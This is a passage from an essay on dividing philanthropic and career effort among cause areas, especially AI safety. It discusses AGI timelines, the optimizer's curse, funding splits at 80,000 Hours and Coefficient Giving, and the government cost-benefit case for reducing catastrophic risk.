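He adds that plans for an early arrival leave more options open. Someone who prepares for AGI in 2027 still has years to make a new plan if it comes later, while someone who prepares for 2045 has no time to do so if it comes early. The work may also transfer better. Researchers who learn to monitor today's models can use many of the same skills on later ones, but a student halfway through a doctorate has little to offer if AGI arrives that year.

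How much this matters depends on how much of its value the work keeps if AI arrives at a different time than planned for. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late, and work is worth 1 unit in the scenario it was designed for. Suppose also that work for a late arrival keeps a tenth of its value if AI comes early. Its expected value is then 0.82 units (0.8 + 0.02). If work for an early arrival keeps half its value when AI comes late, its expected value is 0.6 units. If it keeps four-fifths, its expected value is 0.84, slightly more than that of work for a late arrival, even though a late arrival is four times as likely.

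Some work transfers badly between long and short AI timelines, in either direction. Movements and international agreements can take a decade to build, which can't be compressed into the last year. Measures that make sense only in an emergency can do harm if there isn't one. For example, a company that rushed to build frontier models because it expected AGI in 2027 would have made the world less safe if it could have waited. The argument from transfer is therefore convincing for technical research and for laws that work under many conditions, but it doesn't support every project called urgent.

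### The 2027 scenario at the end of 2026

When MacAskill and Taylor published their note, the end of 2027 was about 23 months away. Now, at the end of 2026, it is 12. A project that needs nine months to hire staff and get started would have had 14 months of useful work if it had begun in January 2026, but would have only three if it began now. On that measure alone, its value in the 2027 scenario has fallen by nearly four-fifths, which is enough to reverse the comparison with 2035 for most people who aren't already in position.

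METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic makes full automation by the end of 2027 harder to rule out, while the models' poor results on open-ended research are evidence against it. Both findings are compatible with there still being a small but serious chance of it.

Anyone already doing safety research at an AI company, or advising officials who can act within months, still has good reason to plan for 2027. They can put existing monitoring methods into use, tighten security and agree in advance on what would make the company stop. Some important decisions would also come after automation, so people who weren't ready in time might still help. Newcomers would do better to aim a few years later. MacAskill and Taylor advised people working to prevent takeover to plan for dates two to ten years away, which now means the end of 2028 at the earliest.

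## Dividing effort and correcting overestimates

A funder who compares a dozen areas and backs the one with the highest estimate will probably be disappointed. An area can rank first because it is good or because it was overestimated, and picking the highest estimate selects for both. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that even when the estimates are unbiased, the chosen option is worth less on average than its estimate.

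The online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an example in which someone compares three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. The average overestimate grows with the number of options, to about 1.5 with ten and about 2.5 with a hundred.

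The curse is weaker when one option is far better than the others, because errors in the estimates would not change which option is chosen. Smith and Winkler reported this pattern again in 2007, when they corrected some of the paper's figures. The curse is stronger for options with poor evidence, whose estimates can be far too high.

### Correcting the estimates

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. If the true values and the errors both follow a bell curve, then:

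corrected value = m + D × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average true value across areas, and D is the weight an estimate should get in the formula Thorstad cites. D also equals s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is the standard deviation of the errors.

Suppose true values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10.

| | Estimate | Error | D | Corrected value |
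|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 100 | 30 | 100/(100 + 900) = 0.1 | 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 19 |
| Area B | 40 | 5 | 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8 | 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 34 |

The correction reverses the order of the two areas. AI safety resembles area A, with a very high estimate and little evidence, while protective equipment against airborne infection is more like area B. A still has about an 8% chance of being the better area, so the correction doesn't prove that it is worse. If further research cut A's error to 10 and its estimate stayed at 100, its corrected value would be 55 and it would rank first again.

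### Where the prior comes from

The result depends heavily on the prior. If the standard deviation of the true values were more than about 20, A would stay ahead without any new research.

A funder could base the prior on its own record by checking how far earlier projects fell short of their estimates. That works for malaria or housing policy, but nobody has a record of effects on the far future. A funder could also infer the prior from the estimates themselves. Smith and Winkler used a technique of this kind, hierarchical Bayesian analysis, according to the statistics blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). If the estimates for a set of areas have a standard deviation of 20 and a typical error of 15, the true values have a variance of about 400 − 225 = 175, so their standard deviation is about 13. With only nine or ten areas on the list, that figure is very rough.

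It also assumes that AI and asteroid defence belong to the same population. Someone who thinks AI is unlike any earlier technology will reject a prior drawn from ordinary charities. A sceptic can answer that supporters of most causes think theirs is exceptional.

The correction also depends on the shape of the prior. A bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 10 practically rules out a true value of 100, but whether values that high occur is what's in dispute. If areas differ by multiples, as 80,000 Hours' scores imply, it makes more sense to apply the correction to the powers of ten. Suppose a project's estimate is 10,000 times that of a typical project, true values usually vary by a factor of 10, and the error is usually a factor of 100. D is then 0.2, which shrinks four powers of ten to 0.8, so the middle estimate is about 6 times the typical project's value. If true values usually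 vary by a factor of 100 instead, D is 0.5 and the middle estimate is 100 times the typical project's value.

In the first of these cases, the project's expected value is about 50 times that of the typical project. This is well above the middle estimate because it includes a small chance that the project really is hundreds or thousands of times better. People who reject fanaticism may therefore want a larger correction than people who accept it.

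### From a ranking to a division

Even a correct ranking doesn't mean that the top area should get everything. Suppose returns are logarithmic and one area has a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1. A funder with 100 to spend puts x into the heavier area, and the total good is:

3 ln(x) + ln(100 − x)

This is highest when the last dollar does equal good in both areas, so 3/x = 1/(100 − x) and x = 75. The best split is 75 to 25. If returns diminish more slowly (γ = 0.5 in Trammell's formula), it is 90 to 10, and if they diminish faster (γ = 2), about 63 to 37.

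Correcting the estimates changes how the money is divided as well as how the areas rank. If areas A and B started with equal funding, A would get 71% of the money under the raw estimates but 36% under the corrected ones. If the weights were 5,000 to 1, the area with the smaller weight would get 0.02%, so a funder who took Greaves and MacAskill's figures literally would put nearly everything into AI, even with diminishing returns.

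The ideal split applies to all funders' money combined. If other funders have already put 90 into the heavier area and 10 into the lighter one, a new donor with 20 should give it all to the lighter area, because the best division of 120 is 90 to 30. A small donor who divided the 20 in the ideal ratio would leave the lighter area underfunded.

### One person's choice

A person who splits their career 75 to 25 loses much of the benefit of becoming an expert, so a community divides its work mainly by having different people do different things.

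Skill can outweigh the difference between areas. Suppose an extra researcher of average ability does three times as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity, but a virologist would be ten times as productive as average in biosecurity and only average in AI safety. She would do more than three times as much good by staying in biosecurity as by switching. An official who already runs a country's pandemic planning has a similar advantage, because a newcomer would need years to reach that position.

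The best person for a job in one area may still be needed more in another. Suppose Ana would do 10 units of good in AI and 8 in biosecurity, while Ben would do 6 and 1. Ana is better than Ben at both, but if each area has one vacancy, putting her in biosecurity and him in AI produces 14 units, compared with 11 the other way round.

The optimiser's curse also applies to estimates of personal fit. Someone who compares ten careers and picks the one where they expect to excel will probably do less well than they expected. A few months of trial work reduces that error, and usually takes far less time than a doctorate in the wrong field.

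### 80,000 Hours' move to AGI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still advised people on many others. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would put its proactive effort into AGI. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, and that people had limited time to influence it before laws and norms were set. It also judged that it had too few staff to cover AI well while writing about everything else.

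It called the decision a bet and accepted that other areas would become more neglected. It would do little or no research on careers outside AI, although it kept its old articles online and its job board open to other roles. It still didn't think everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI.

In the discussion under *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), one critic, who worked on AI full-time and was mostly persuaded of strong longtermism, thought that central organisations shouldn't commit to a single cause while the top cause remained so uncertain. He cited a survey in which about 30% of people in effective altruism said they wouldn't have got involved if it hadn't focused on their own top cause. Another critic wanted a separate organisation for AI, so that the existing one could keep helping people who weren't ready to accept one view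 of the world. Staff replied that they had considered a separate website, but that the main question was how to use the staff and website they already had. They conceded that they might lose some of their audience, but thought the loss worthwhile because careers differ so much in impact.

Another complaint was that 80,000 Hours now treated the analysis of priorities as finished. Koehler, defending the organisation, replied that people have always needed some intermediate goal in order to do good.

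80,000 Hours is influential in effective altruism. A review it published later that year cites a survey in which 59% of respondents named it as important for their getting involved in the community (80,000 Hours, 2025). A small organisation could easily defend specialising completely, since others could fill the gap, but when an organisation with this much influence changes focus, it changes how the whole community divides its effort. The critics were right to judge the change by that effect. Whether it was a mistake depends on how far the community's effort already was from the best split, which neither side estimated.

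The same review reports that the change went well internally. The first long video on its new channel, about the scenario *AI 2027*, had more than five million views, and AI tools had cut the human work in a candidate search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. These figures don't show how many people took better jobs, or whether those jobs made a catastrophe less likely. In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) keeps the focus on AI but says it would change course if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem.

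### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes the traditional aim as equalising marginal returns within areas and sometimes across them. If another dollar would do more good in one fund than in another, money should move to the first fund until an extra dollar would do as much good in either.

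The table combines figures from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) and *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and training people for the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
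| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| Global health and wellbeing, including farm animals | Not given | Over $400 million | $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations alone |

AI received five to six times as much as biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025. If Coefficient Giving were the only funder and returns were logarithmic, that split would be right for someone who gave AI five to six times the weight of biosecurity. AI and global health have received roughly similar amounts. Nobody who ranked those two on a single long-term scale would divide the money that way, because AI beat bednets by 4,000 to 1 even on Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future's size. Berger writes that some budget decisions are trade-offs between "worldviews", so the division also reflects different views about what matters.

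Other funders concentrate their money more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its 2025 funding to AI and about 7% to biosecurity, according to one forum author's count, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

Berger also explains why equalising marginal returns isn't enough. Some of the best grants didn't exist until staff found a founder or helped create an organisation, so comparing available grants would not have revealed them. In 2019, the foundation gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now takes about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. This success was picked in hindsight, but it shows how a small early grant can create later opportunities to spend.

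A careful division can go out of date quickly. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) set its funding for GiveWell at $175 million, the level at which it expected the last dollar to be about equally valuable in GiveWell's programmes and its own. Seven months later it raised this to $1 billion, calling the increase a one-off. Berger also warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not grow dramatically that year, but by the autumn the foundation was on track to nearly triple it.

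### Whether the choice needs the far future

People can support much of this work without caring about distant generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Combining Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war gives about a 17% risk over a century, or 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

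They propose a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion, which they think would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

1. A cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.
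4. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today.

The programme therefore passes the cost-benefit test even if future generations and foreigners are given no weight. With the cautious inputs it passes only narrowly, and would fail if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that it would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that cut, a more usual value for a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost, so the programme would still pass if both the risk and the cut were a tenth as large.

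Most of the money would go to pandemic measures, with at most $10 billion for AI, so the total provides little evidence about AI by itself. On the same cautious inputs, $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. The pandemic measures have firmer support. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost.

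The argument leaves out work whose benefits come mostly after people now alive have died. Shulman and Thornley's main example is refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It presumably also leaves out rules for settling space, much of the work on improving futures in which humanity survives, and any safety measure too expensive for present people to want. It gives work on nuclear risk a higher priority than longtermists would, because a nuclear war is much more likely to kill billions than to end civilisation.

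Shulman and Thornley think longtermists lose little by accepting these limits in politics. The most effective measures already pass the test, and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. If safer laboratories and early detection would each halve a 1% risk, the first to be adopted would remove half a percentage point and the second only a quarter. Voters may also pay something for the future out of conviction. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion, which they consider enough for extensive refuges. But a government that imposed heavy costs for tiny reductions in risk would lose voters' support.

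A private donor should apply a stricter standard than a government. Governments will pay millions of dollars to save a life, but a donor can save one for about $4,000 by funding bednets. If the programme cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about five million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. If it cut the risk by 0.5 points, each life would cost $16,000. AI safety might do better. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, $1 billion would save about 80,000 people now alive, at $12,500 each. Using the AI specialists' 3% risk of extinction lowers the cost per life to about $400. But Coefficient Giving alone now plans to spend over 30 times what Greaves and MacAskill found a major foundation was spending in 2020, and if returns are logarithmic, that growth would cancel the gain.

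So a government doesn't need longtermism to spend much more on preventing catastrophe. But a donor who cares equally about everyone alive today, and only about them, has no clear reason to prefer AI to bednets. Some commenters on 80,000 Hours' decision said that parents don't need a theory to fear something that could kill their children. Others replied that this fear is reasonable but doesn't show that the next charitable dollar does more good on AI than on malaria or factory farming.

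### Reviewing the decision

A decision that rests on so many estimates needs a written record, made before the results come in. The record should list the claims behind the choice, what would reverse each one, and when to check. For a donor who chose AI safety in late 2026, it might look like this:

| Claim | What would reverse it | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| AGI could well arrive by the mid-2030s | Two years without progress on open-ended research tasks | Every six months |
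| The field can still use more money | The best project turned down for lack of money is a weak one | Before each large gift |
| This organisation reduces the risk | Nobody outside it can name a decision that it changed | After two years |
| AI beats the next-best area after correction | A careful new estimate puts another area ahead | Once a year |

80,000 Hours' current strategy lists five claims about AI, including that systems able to do most economically valuable cognitive work will probably exist by 2040, but sets no thresholds for abandoning them. A commenter on the 2025 announcement, untanglerfish, had suggested that the organization publicly commit to returning to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. Thresholds like these are crude, and a benchmark can turn out to measure the wrong thing, but setting them makes evidence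 against the claims harder to explain away.

The most important warning sign is that every consideration supports work the person already preferred. If five independent considerations were each equally likely to favour either option, all five would favour the preferred one only one time in 32. The option may be that good, but the person may also have stopped looking once they had the answer they wanted. A useful check is to ask a colleague who prefers another area to write the strongest case for that area, then see whether any estimate changes.

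It is also a bad sign if the reasons keep changing while the conclusion stays the same. A programme officer who backed a project because they expected AGI in two years, and still backs it after moving their estimate to 2040, should be able to say what the project would do with the extra time.
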